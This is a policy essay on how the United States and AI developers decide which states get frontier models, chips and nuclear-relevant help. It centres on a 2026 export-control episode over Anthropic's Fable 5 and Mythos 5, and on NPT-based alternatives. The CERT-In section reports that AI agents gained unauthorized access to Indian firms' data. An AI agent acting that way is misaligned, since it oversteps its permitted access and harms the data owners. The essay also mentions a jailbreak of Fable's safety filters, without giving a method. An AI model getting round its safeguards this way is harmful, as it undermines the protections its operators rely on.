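A developer that serves Los Alamos but would turn away its Pakistani counterpart has already judged one nuclear weapons program acceptable. Such judgements usually rest on a state's relationship with the United States. On this view, partners should get the best models and chips and rivals should get as little as possible, and which side a country is on matters more than how much a model would add to its weapons.

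American officials and AI executives have defended the view openly. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 offered American AI to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the Washington Post in July 2024 that either the United States and its allies or authoritarian states would shape the technology. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in an October 2024 essay that "a coalition of democracies" should use its lead in AI to hold off adversaries and share the benefits with a widening circle of supporters. Anthropic still reasons partly in these terms. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the company's head of global affairs, called India the world's largest democracy when he explained why Anthropic wanted a laboratory there.

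Sorting states by alliance makes some sense. Washington does not fear British or French warheads, so it has less reason to guard against an AI model helping those programs than against one helping North Korea's. A friendly state that is refused access can also turn to China. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026 for anyone to download, at about one-seventh of the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, according to ORF Middle East, the Dubai branch of an Indian think tank. Governments also generally know who their allies are, while hardly anyone outside a weapons laboratory can measure how much a model would help the work there.

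### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic launched two related models in June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters against hacking. Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, went only to organisations Anthropic had selected through its Project Glasswing program. That spring, according to ORF Middle East, the White House had blocked a plan to expand the program from about 50 organisations to 120, citing national security and limited computing power. By early June Anthropic had nevertheless extended access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

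On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not permanent residents. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

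The order did not distinguish between allies and rivals. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the order treated its British staff as foreign, along with Japanese banks, Israeli software firms, Indian hospitals and people in Beijing. The episode is therefore poor evidence that Washington sorts states into partners and rivals when it acts in a hurry. Alliances became relevant afterwards, when other governments tried to regain access.

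G7 leaders met at Evian in France the following Monday. Several delegations raised access with US officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. They discussed a scheme to readmit selected "trusted partners", which a diplomat said could be countries or companies, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. A White House official said the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies". Japan belongs to the G7, but India, Pakistan, Israel and Iran do not.

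India raised the matter in Washington later that month, at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's technology ministry, said US officials had assured his delegation that access, once provided, "will not be cut off". He called this "an understanding". *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands* (Seth, 2026) quotes no American official confirming it. Even on Krishnan's account, the promise protects only access that India already has and would not oblige Washington to let India use the next restricted model.

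On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos for American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The first trusted partners therefore included no foreign governments, although the G7 talks had raised that possibility. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place.

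Four days later, on 30 June, Commerce withdrew the whole June order. In a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model. He attributed the change to a new evaluation of diversion risk. In a letter seen by Reuters, he also linked it to Anthropic's promises to detect and address security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to DW. Lutnick said the two sides had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July.

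Commerce can still do the same again. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that developers now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal". He had been asked what would happen if a company ignored a June executive order, which sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release and help it choose trusted partners for early access. S&P Global (2026) reported the hearing and Democrats' complaints that major policy is now made through private letters to single companies.

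### What Washington said it feared

Commerce gave Anthropic no written explanation of the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's filters. It said a demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described a much more serious problem. Rozenshtein reports him as saying that a trusted partner of both sides had shown a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model.

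The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was, but both describe a hacking problem. Neither mentions chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Krishnan also described what he heard in Washington in general terms, saying the Americans worried about "how these models could potentially be used".

The legal basis supports the same conclusion. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce relied on a provision for interim controls on emerging technology and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. It did not invoke the separate sections of the export regulations on nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons programs. The intelligence rule covers countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but not India, Pakistan, Israel or Japan. Harvard Law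 Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter nevertheless covered all foreign nationals and did not identify any intelligence use that the models would make possible.

The government also did not consult widely. Kessler told the committee that an order of this kind does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. The Energy Department runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, so the officials best placed to judge nuclear uplift did not have to be involved in the decision. Kessler said the government's assessment came from elsewhere in the Commerce Department, and he pointed to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

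Nothing on the public record shows that weapons uplift played a part. The government has not published the centre's assessment, which may include a concern about weapons that officials did not disclose. But lawyers were questioning Commerce's authority and a customer had sued, so officials had good reason to mention a nuclear or biological danger if they had found one.

### India's access since July

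India's government still did not have access to Mythos after the US lifted its export controls. On 13 July Krishnan said that talks with Anthropic and US authorities were continuing. IANS (2026), in *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost*, named American export restrictions as the main hurdle, two weeks after Commerce had withdrawn them. Meanwhile CERT-In, the national agency that responds to cyberattacks, tested software with substitute models that offered around 60 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities. Some Indian organisations may already have had access to Mythos, because Anthropic's June expansion included India, but the company did not name the recipients.

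CERT-In obtained access to Anthropic's Mythos model in the autumn to help with India's cyber defences. The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* reports that the agency is keeping its experiments small and controlled because it does not want to send sensitive government data to servers it does not control. The agency has other reasons for caution. The same newspaper reports that AI agents belonging to Anthropic and OpenAI had gained unauthorised access to the data of Indian firms. It also cites a June Financial Times report that Anthropic engineers were helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations.

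Private firms have followed. Data Ingenious, a software and internet company in Jaipur, announced on 21 November that it had access to Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released on 9 November. Anthropic gives access only to organisations that pass its Cyber Verification Program, and their tier determines what they may do. Data Ingenious did not disclose its tier, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the claim of access comes from the company itself.

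On 3 December 2026 Anthropic announced the Indian laboratory that Cuéllar had been explaining. It should open in early 2027 and will apply existing Claude models to public services. Other possible uses include cyber defence. India is the second-largest market for Claude's consumer service, after the United States, so its democracy is probably not Anthropic's only reason for choosing it.

### Chips, accounts and membership

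Before 2026, disputes over access were mostly about chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers, much as Washington had done for computer exports in the 1990s. Eighteen close partners, including Japan and South Korea, could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, including Iran, could buy practically none. Most other countries were in the middle tier, which capped each at the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington. India, Pakistan and Israel were all in the middle tier.

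Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained in February 2025 that the middle tier included friends of the United States, who would buy from China. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally rescind the tiers until 19 November 2026, in a new rule that, according to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed.

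Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule restores an older licence requirement for sending advanced chips to countries in certain groups. One group consists of states whose missile programs worry the United States, including Pakistan and Israel. When Commerce first applied the requirement to this group in 2023, it exempted any state that was also on one of its lists of favoured trading partners. Israel was on such a list but Pakistan was not, so of the two only Pakistan needed a licence. Unless Commerce has changed the exemption, this is still the case. India is outside the restricted groups.

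The rule also covers rented chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide companies based in countries under a US arms embargo with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Iran among these countries. Pakistan is not under a US arms embargo, so a Pakistani company may rent chips in a Frankfurt data centre that it would need a licence to import.

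Account access follows a simpler division. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of countries where they offer their services. In 2025 both lists included India, Pakistan, Israel and Japan, and neither included Iran. In September 2025 Anthropic also excluded companies anywhere in the world controlled by owners in unsupported places such as China. The lists separate embargoed and hostile states from all others but do not rank the others, so a Pakistani engineer could buy the same subscription as a Japanese engineer.

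Pax Silica is more selective. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, lists seven founders in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The South China Morning Post remarked on India's absence at the time, but India joined two months later. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) named members in June that included several Gulf states but neither Pakistan nor Iran. On 15 November, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and others signed a further declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed to protect sensitive technologies and set up working groups on AI policy, supply chains and security.

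| State | Chip tier, January 2025 (never enforced) | Chip rule, November 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic country lists, 2025 | Pax Silica | Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Middle | No licence for the country as such | On both | Joined February 2026 | CERT-In and, by its own account, one company |
| Pakistan | Middle | Licence needed | On both | Not among members named in June 2026 | None known |
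| Israel | Middle | No licence, if the 2023 exemption stands | On both | Founder | Unconfirmed |
| Japan | Top | No licence for the country as such | On both | Founder | Unconfirmed |
| Iran | Bottom | Embargoed | On neither | No | No |

Only Iran has the same position in every column. Japan's position is nearly as consistent, although its citizens lost access to Fable and Mythos in June along with everyone else. The order of the other three depends on the list, and Pakistan's position ranges from the same as Japan's to that of an outsider.

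Membership of Pax Silica does not guarantee access either. Singapore, a founder, signed the November declaration on the day BIS announced its new chip rule. That rule added Singapore to the places that need a licence, because of the risk that chips will leak to China. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates also signed the declaration, and both belong to the missile group.

### Indian laboratories and Pakistani firms

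The Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a US licence to receive controlled goods, is the clearest case of Washington sorting nuclear programs by alliance. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security removed the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the Indira Gandhi Centre for Atomic Research and the state company Indian Rare Earths from the list. Washington had restricted Indian nuclear bodies after the 1998 tests. Scientists at the Bhabha centre had helped design the devices India tested, and the centre's reactors supplied plutonium for weapons. The bureau justified the removal by citing the benefits of joint work on energy.

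In March 2025, under a new president, BIS added more than a dozen Pakistani companies to the same list. It accused some of contributing to nuclear activities outside international inspection and others of helping Pakistan's missile program. India also has nuclear activities outside inspection, including the plutonium stocks that Frieß and colleagues count, and it too is working on missiles with several warheads. It would be hard to justify, on the basis of weapons alone, taking India's main weapons laboratory off the list and putting Pakistani suppliers on it within the same three months.

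There are good reasons other than alliance for treating India and Pakistan differently. The Pakistani firms were mostly alleged to be buying for a hidden program, whereas the Indian bodies are known institutions that also do civil research. A network around the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and India has no comparable record. But these reasons concern conduct, so the same test would exclude a partner with Pakistan's record and accept a rival with India's.

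American export rules still restrict supplies to India's weapons program. Exporters need a licence, whoever the buyer is, if they know their goods will go to uninspected nuclear work. Since the Bhabha centre was taken off the list, the restriction depends on what the seller knows about how the centre will use the goods, rather than on the centre's name. That is a real concession, because a laboratory that does both civil and military work can easily give a civil reason for buying a server.

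The rules for using models have changed less. Anthropic's ban on weapons work and its nuclear filter apply equally to an engineer at the Bhabha centre and one in Lahore, and neither the June episode nor its aftermath relaxed them for partners. In practice, alliance affects which states get chips and restricted cyber models but, except in the case of the United States itself, has little visible effect on which weapons questions a model answers.

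### Pakistan, Israel and the meaning of partner

Pakistan has been a major non-NATO ally of the United States for longer than India has been a US defence partner. In December 2024 the State Department sanctioned the state body that develops Pakistan's long-range missiles, and a senior White House official warned that such missiles might one day reach the United States. Six months later President Trump hosted Pakistan's army chief for lunch at the White House. An AI company that sorted states by alliance would have had to decide which of these events to go by, even though the danger from Pakistan's highly enriched uranium had not changed between them.

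Israel's position looks steadier. It moved from the middle chip tier in January 2025 to founding membership in Pax Silica eleven months later. Erez Askal, head of its national AI directorate, called the November declaration a milestone for the "founding alliance" (Israel National News, *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*). In June, the United States held its first three-way economic dialogue with Israel and the United Arab Emirates at the Pax Silica summit (Jewish Insider, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026).

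Yet an American company restricted Israel's military during the same period. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had stored huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and in September switched off some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Brad Smith said the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country. Microsoft kept its other Israeli government business, including cybersecurity.

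Microsoft restricted one customer because of how that customer was using the product. The US government had not asked for the restriction, and it was unrelated to Israel's nuclear arsenal. The case suggests that developers can treat users within a partner state differently. By the same reasoning, a company could sell to Indian banks and refuse the parts of the Bhabha centre that work on weapons, provided it could identify them. Microsoft acted only after journalists told it what was on its own servers, so even a company that wants to make such distinctions may need outside help.

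Treaty allies also complicate the idea of a partner, though to a lesser degree. The United States shares more with some allies than with others, as in AUKUS, which gives Australia submarine reactors but offers none to Japan.

### Objections from India and the Gulf

The June shutdown affected Indian companies. Hours before the order, Anthropic had announced a partnership with Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest software exporter, to provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries. Tata could still use older models, but Mint warned that further bans could make Indian firms lose contracts and stop start-ups' applications from running. Thomas Vallianeth, a lawyer at the Indian firm Trilegal, told Business Standard that "model access is now a supply-chain risk". He advised companies to buy from several regions and to run some models on their own machines.

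An opinion piece in Mint objected that the government had not explained what would trigger an order like June's or how anyone could challenge it. Without such standards, it argued, outsiders could not tell safety measures from industrial policy. The objection applies especially to sorting by alliance, because a partner whose access depends on Washington's goodwill, rather than on published conditions, has to guess whether it will get the next model.

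Nishtha Gupta, a political risk analyst, thinks partnership itself is the problem. In *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (2026), she estimates that 90% of India's AI computing runs on American servers. When India joined Pax Silica, a US official praised it for saying "no to weaponized dependency". Gupta calls the result "managed dependency", on terms set in Washington. She also worries that a supplier could apply less visible pressure than a shutdown by slowing a model down or substituting an older one. A military customer might not be able to tell during an operation whether this was deliberate.

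Siddharth Yadav of ORF Middle East reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He expects Washington to turn its April intervention over Mythos into a lasting system of control, and American agencies to scrutinise firms in friendly states that build on Chinese models, as they did with Huawei's telephone equipment in the Gulf and elsewhere. A partner would then need permission to use the best American model and would face suspicion for using a Chinese one. He advises such states to keep the ability to switch suppliers. Gulf states also have reason to worry about physical attacks. Gupta notes that Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the 2026 war.

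Washington responded to India with the assurance that Krishnan described, and to the wider group by offering membership, which governments have kept accepting. India and the United Arab Emirates signed the November declaration five months after the shutdown, so they apparently think that access to American AI is worth the dependence. Their alternatives are also less secure than they look. Reuters reported in July, according to Business Standard, that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to their best models but had not decided. Gupta concedes that such countries can choose only between different degrees of dependency.

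A war between two customers is a harder problem for the alliance view. Gupta asks what a cloud or model provider should do when both sides of a border conflict rely on it, and she finds no international rule that would require it to stay neutral or even to give notice before cutting one side off. India and Pakistan, for example, fought in May 2025, when both were on OpenAI's and Anthropic's country lists. Each also has a formal defence relationship with Washington, so a provider that wanted to back the American partner would have to choose between them.

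## Sorting states by treaty membership and inspections

If AI access depended on treaty membership and inspections, partners would have to guess less about Washington's goodwill, because anyone can look up who has joined the NPT and what inspectors found. Under this approach, AI help to a nuclear program is dangerous if the program is outside the NPT and its inspections, even if it belongs to a friendly state. Japan would easily qualify for access, India, Pakistan and Israel would not, and Iran would be judged on its record with the IAEA whatever its relations with the United States.

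No large AI developer has published a rule that sorts states by treaty membership and inspections. But governments applied such a rule to nuclear trade for years, and in 2008 they made an exception for India.

### The case for a common standard

Defenders of a common standard mostly argue from incentives. More than 180 states have promised not to build nuclear weapons and have let inspectors in, partly in return for civil nuclear technology. If a state that refused this bargain can get the same technology, the states that kept their promise gain less from it. Leonard Weiss raised this concern in *U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation* about the American plan to resume nuclear trade with India. As a Senate aide, he had helped draft the 1978 law that made comprehensive safeguards a condition of major American nuclear exports.

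NPT members have collectively taken the same position. Their 1995 conference endorsed comprehensive safeguards as a condition of nuclear supply. In 2000, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear States Do Not Comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2015), they called on India, Israel and Pakistan to join as non-nuclear-weapon states "promptly and without condition".

Inspections also produce evidence that neither a company nor a friendly government has. Each year the IAEA lists the states where it can conclude that all nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. A developer that relied on this list would not have to judge Japanese or Iranian intentions itself, and would be harder to accuse of favouritism. The list and the inspections behind it cover nuclear material, not warhead design.

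India has long objected that the treaty discriminates by date. After the 1998 tests, Madeleine Albright, then US secretary of state, ruled out amending the NPT for India or Pakistan (Carnegie Endowment, 1998). India will not disarm to join while China and Pakistan keep their weapons. Membership is also an imperfect sign of good conduct, since Iraq and Libya both ran secret nuclear programs while they were members. A rule based on membership alone would have favoured them over India, so most defenders of the standard put at least as much weight on inspections.

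### What Articles I and II ask of AI hosts

Under Article I of the NPT, each of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promises "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce any non-nuclear-weapon State" to make or acquire nuclear weapons, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Text of the Treaty*. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, DeepSeek is Chinese, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Mistral is French, so the promise applies to the governments of the countries that host most of the strongest models. Under Article II, members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them and not to seek or receive help in making them.

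Article I covers help to "any" non-nuclear-weapon state, whether or not that state has joined the treaty. NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear security, explains that the treaty puts every country that misses the 1967 cutoff in this class. India therefore still counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state under Article I despite its arsenal, as do Pakistan and Israel. Article II binds only members, so if the US government helped India design a warhead, the United States would violate the treaty but India, which never joined, would not.

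After the 1998 tests, the UN Security Council confirmed the classification for India and Pakistan in resolution 1172, which it adopted unanimously (United Nations, 1998). The resolution recalled that neither country could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state. It also encouraged all governments to prevent exports of equipment, materials or technology that could "in any way assist" the two countries' nuclear weapons or ballistic missile programs. This encouragement is weaker than an order, but it covers missiles, which Article I does not, and it would be hard to argue that "technology" excludes a capable AI model. The resolution does not mention Israel, which had announced no test.

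Article I does not forbid helping another recognised nuclear-weapon state, short of handing over the weapons themselves. It therefore allows the United States and Britain to share warhead design information, as they have since 1958. OpenAI's agreement with Los Alamos does not conflict with the treaty either. Sorting states by treaty membership therefore gives a reason to accept Los Alamos as a customer and refuse its Pakistani counterpart, which a single rule for all state programs could not.

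Article I of the treaty binds only members with nuclear weapons, so it does not apply to Canada or the United Arab Emirates, which also have AI developers. Article III obliges all members to require safeguards on the nuclear material and specialised equipment they export, but it does not mention knowledge. Some lawyers argue that helping another member break Article II would defeat the purpose of the treaty, though this is not explicit in the text.

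### Private companies and software

The NPT binds governments, and they apply it to companies through national law. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), no US person may "support" the design, production or maintenance of nuclear explosive devices in most countries without a licence. BIS applies the rule to US persons wherever they are. The Department of Energy separately controls assistance to foreign nuclear industries, including electronic transfers and the sharing of knowledge and expertise. An American company that knowingly set up a model for Pakistan's warhead designers would need a licence, which Washington would be very unlikely to grant.

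These rules do not follow the treaty exactly. The licence requirement for nuclear explosive work exempts a list of countries, mostly European allies along with Japan. Article I has no such list, and Japan is a non-nuclear-weapon state, so to keep its treaty promise the US government would need to use other laws to stop American help with a Japanese bomb. The Energy Department has a separate list of countries that can receive most civil nuclear assistance without case-by-case permission. Japan and South Korea are on this list, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix A to Part 810*, and India, Iran and Israel are not. When the department revised its rules in the Federal Register (2015), it kept India, Russia and China among the countries that need specific authorisation.

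The law is much less clear about help that a company gives unknowingly. International law does not usually treat a private company's acts, such as a chatbot's answer to an anonymous engineer, as acts of its government, though granting an export licence is a government act. *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty*, from the Arms Control Association, explains that under the general law of state responsibility, a state assists a violation only if it knows the circumstances. Masters writes in the *Nonproliferation Review* that many private firms could unknowingly supply most of the tools for a weapon, because much of the equipment has other uses. An AI company's tests complicate a defence of ignorance. If the company told the US government that a model gave substantial help with warheads, and the government still allowed its sale, officials could hardly say they did not know. No court or treaty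 meeting has decided such a case.

Lawyers also disagree about how far "in any way" extends. The phrase reappears in the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reads it broadly, to include omissions as well as actions, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on assistance, encouragement, or inducement* includes help to companies and individuals. These readings apply to the Non-Proliferation Treaty only by analogy, since none of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states has joined the ban treaty, and the ban covers help to "anyone" while the older treaty's Article I covers help to states. The Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* finds the older treaty's articles deeply ambiguous on NATO's nuclear sharing, which governments have argued about for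 decades.

American export law does not clearly cover software that stays on the seller's computers. Commerce treated remote use of Fable and Mythos as an export in June 2026, but Mayer Brown notes that Commerce took the opposite view of cloud software in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was still considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. Harvard Law Review attributes an alternative theory to Rozenshtein, that an individual answer could count as controlled "technology" if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. That would fit weapons questions well, but a company would have to check millions of answers one by one, and Just Security observes that Congress and the agencies designed the export rules for discrete transfers.

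NPT members have barely discussed this. Alvira (2025), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, found that their talks on AI up to May 2025 were vague and covered only military uses, focusing mainly on the demand that humans control the decision to launch. Pan and Cheng, in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, considered the review process too gridlocked to deal with AI-assisted proliferation.

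### The exception for India

India's 1974 nuclear explosion broke its promises to Canada and the United States to use their nuclear exports only for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members follow voluntary guidelines. According to Varadarajan (2008), the group agreed in Warsaw in 1992 to make comprehensive safeguards a condition of supply to non-nuclear-weapon states. India would not open its weapons plants to inspection, so the rule shut it out of most nuclear trade.

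In July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to end that isolation. Congress passed the Hyde Act in December 2006, which let the president waive American safeguards requirements for India on certain conditions. India drew up a plan to separate its civil and military facilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2012), India would put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection and exclude the other eight, along with its breeder reactors, its enrichment plants, nearly all its reprocessing and a prototype naval reactor. It also excluded some facilities only because they stood near sensitive ones.

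The IAEA's board approved India's safeguards agreement by consensus on 1 August 2008, though several governments were unhappy. *Cable 08UNVIEVIENNA437* (2008), an American account of the meeting leaked by WikiLeaks, records that Iraq warned against setting a precedent for Israel. Iran and Malaysia, which were not board members, called the American deal with India a double standard.

When the suppliers met that August, they proposed more than 50 amendments to the American draft, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2008). They met again in September, for three days instead of the planned two. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* names Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland as the leading critics. They wanted trade to stop if India tested again and a ban on selling India enrichment and reprocessing technology. India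 insisted on an exemption without such conditions. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest. Lewis (2008) wrote that China apparently tried to block the deal behind the scenes until Bush appealed to President Hu Jintao.

The objectors gave way after a statement on 5 September by India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008) lists the Indian commitments on which the group based its decision. India would separate its civil facilities, accept IAEA safeguards on them and sign an additional protocol. It would not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lack it, and would bring its export controls into line with the group's. It would also continue its moratorium on testing and work towards a treaty to end the production of bomb material. The Congressional Research Service found nothing new in Mukherjee's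 statement. A day earlier, a spokesman for his party had said that, if the national interest required it, "we are ready to test not once, not twice but a hundred times".

In return, suppliers could sell India nuclear items, including dual-use equipment and software, for use in inspected civil facilities. The waiver did not automatically end trade if India conducted a nuclear test. Any member could call a meeting, but the group decides by consensus, so one member sympathetic to India could block a cut-off. New Zealand declared that a test would make the exemption "null and void", but the waiver does not say this. US law, however, requires US trade to stop after a test unless the president intervenes.

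Reactions to the decision differed widely. *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008) welcomed recognition of India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials". The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". One diplomat told Reuters that people in the room had met the decision with complete silence.

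Congress approved the American agreement within a month, by 298 to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. It also required the president to certify that the agreement was consistent with Article I of the NPT, which Bush did in October 2008 without giving reasons. By 2012 the French company Areva had delivered 300 tonnes of uranium, Kazakhstan was supplying more, and Russia was building two reactors, but US firms had not begun to trade because they feared India's accident liability law. India's additional protocol required little beyond information on nuclear exports. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group ruled out sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to states outside the NPT, which The Hindu regarded as a breach of the 2008 bargain.

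Neither the praise for the deal nor the alarm about it has proved quite right. India has not tested again, and no member has left the NPT over the deal. But India's arsenal has grown, and the plutonium in its power-reactor fuel remains largely uninspected. Critics argued in 2008 that imported fuel would free India's scarce domestic uranium for bombs. This has probably happened, at least in part, though it is hard to measure. AI could have a similar effect, because a model that does routine engineering for India's civil reactors leaves its weapons engineers more time.

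### Why Pakistan and Israel got nothing similar

Pakistan asked for the same treatment as India, and the United States refused. The Khan network's sales were an obvious reason, since India's strongest argument was that it had never spread nuclear technology. Commerce mattered too. Varadarajan described India's economy as a magnet for global business interests, and Pakistan offered suppliers a much smaller market. China has nevertheless built reactors for Pakistan, arguing that it had agreed to do so before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004.

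Israel reportedly circulated criteria in 2007 under which suppliers could trade with some states outside the treaty, but suppliers did not adopt them. Israel also had a difficulty that India did not, because it could not publish a plan to separate civil from military facilities without admitting that it had military ones. Iraq's warning at the IAEA suggests that Arab states would have fiercely opposed an exception for Israel.

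The suppliers wrote an exception for India instead of general criteria that any state outside the treaty could meet, and critics had reason to think that friendship and trade decided the choice. A developer could still borrow the exception's structure by serving only the inspected half of a country's nuclear industry. An Indian power station could then use a less restricted model for reactor physics, while the Bhabha centre could not. Use of the model would be easier to monitor than use of fuel, because a company that runs the model on its own servers can read the questions. The answers would be harder to control, because nothing stops an engineer at the power station from passing one to a colleague at the Bhabha centre.

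### Iran, Japan and Israel under the treaty rule

Iran's case shows why treaty membership alone cannot determine access. Iran was a member with inspectors at its enrichment plants until June 2025, so its formal status was better than India's. The IAEA's board then found it in breach, and inspectors have since lost track of its enriched uranium. A rule that depends on inspections would now exclude Iran from any help with nuclear work. It would also need to include conditions for regaining access, which a rule based on alliance never does.

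However, a member can withdraw from the NPT on three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003. Suppliers can at least ask for a reactor or its fuel back, but nobody can take back what a country's engineers have learned from a model. Basing access on treaty membership is therefore riskier for AI than for uranium, and riskiest with members whose commitment is weakening.

Japan benefits more than any other state from the rule. All of its nuclear material is under inspection, so a strict reading treats Japanese engineers the same as Canadian ones, despite Japan's plutonium stock and short path to a bomb. Defenders would say that inspectors would quickly notice if Japan diverted plutonium. But inspectors might not notice warhead design work that used none, so the rule relies partly on Japan's promise not to do such work. South Korea's case is a reason for caution about the inspection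 record itself. In 2004 it admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium in 2000. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not formally find a breach. The amount was tiny and Seoul cooperated, but some Iranians have since asked whether an American ally was always going to be judged more gently.

Israel has never declared its arsenal, which makes it hard to classify by almost any method other than a treaty rule. Testers cannot measure how much a model adds to a program whose starting point they do not know, and American officials avoid confirming that the program exists. A treaty rule can exclude Israel without anyone accusing it of anything, because its absence from the NPT and its uninspected site at Dimona are public facts. According to Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Israel secretly built a bomb in 1967, after the treaty's cutoff for nuclear-weapon states.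 Article IX also requires a nuclear explosion, and Israel has never announced one, so it does not qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

An access decision made on that basis would still be hard to explain in public. Suppose an American company refused to sell a nuclear physics tool to Israel's atomic energy commission but sold it to Japan's. The company could truthfully say that Israel accepts only item-specific safeguards, but Israeli officials and everyone else would hear an allegation about Dimona.

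### The map for chemical and biological weapons

Treaties sort states very differently for the biological and chemical weapons that Anthropic's thresholds now cover. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, ban those weapons for every member and have no class of recognised possessors like the NPT's five. Each also forbids members to help anyone else get the weapons, so American help to a French biological weapons program would violate the convention just as help to a Pakistani one would.

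| State | NPT | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Never joined | Member | Member; declared a stockpile of mustard agent and finished destroying it in 2009 |
| Pakistan | Never joined | Member | Member; declared no stockpile |
| Israel | Never joined | Never signed | Signed in 1993, has not ratified |
| Iran | Member, disputed record | Member | Member; the United States has accused it since 2018 of incomplete declarations |
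| Japan | Member | Member | Member; still clearing shells its army abandoned in China |
| South Korea | Member | Member | Member; destroyed a stockpile by 2008 without publicly acknowledging it |

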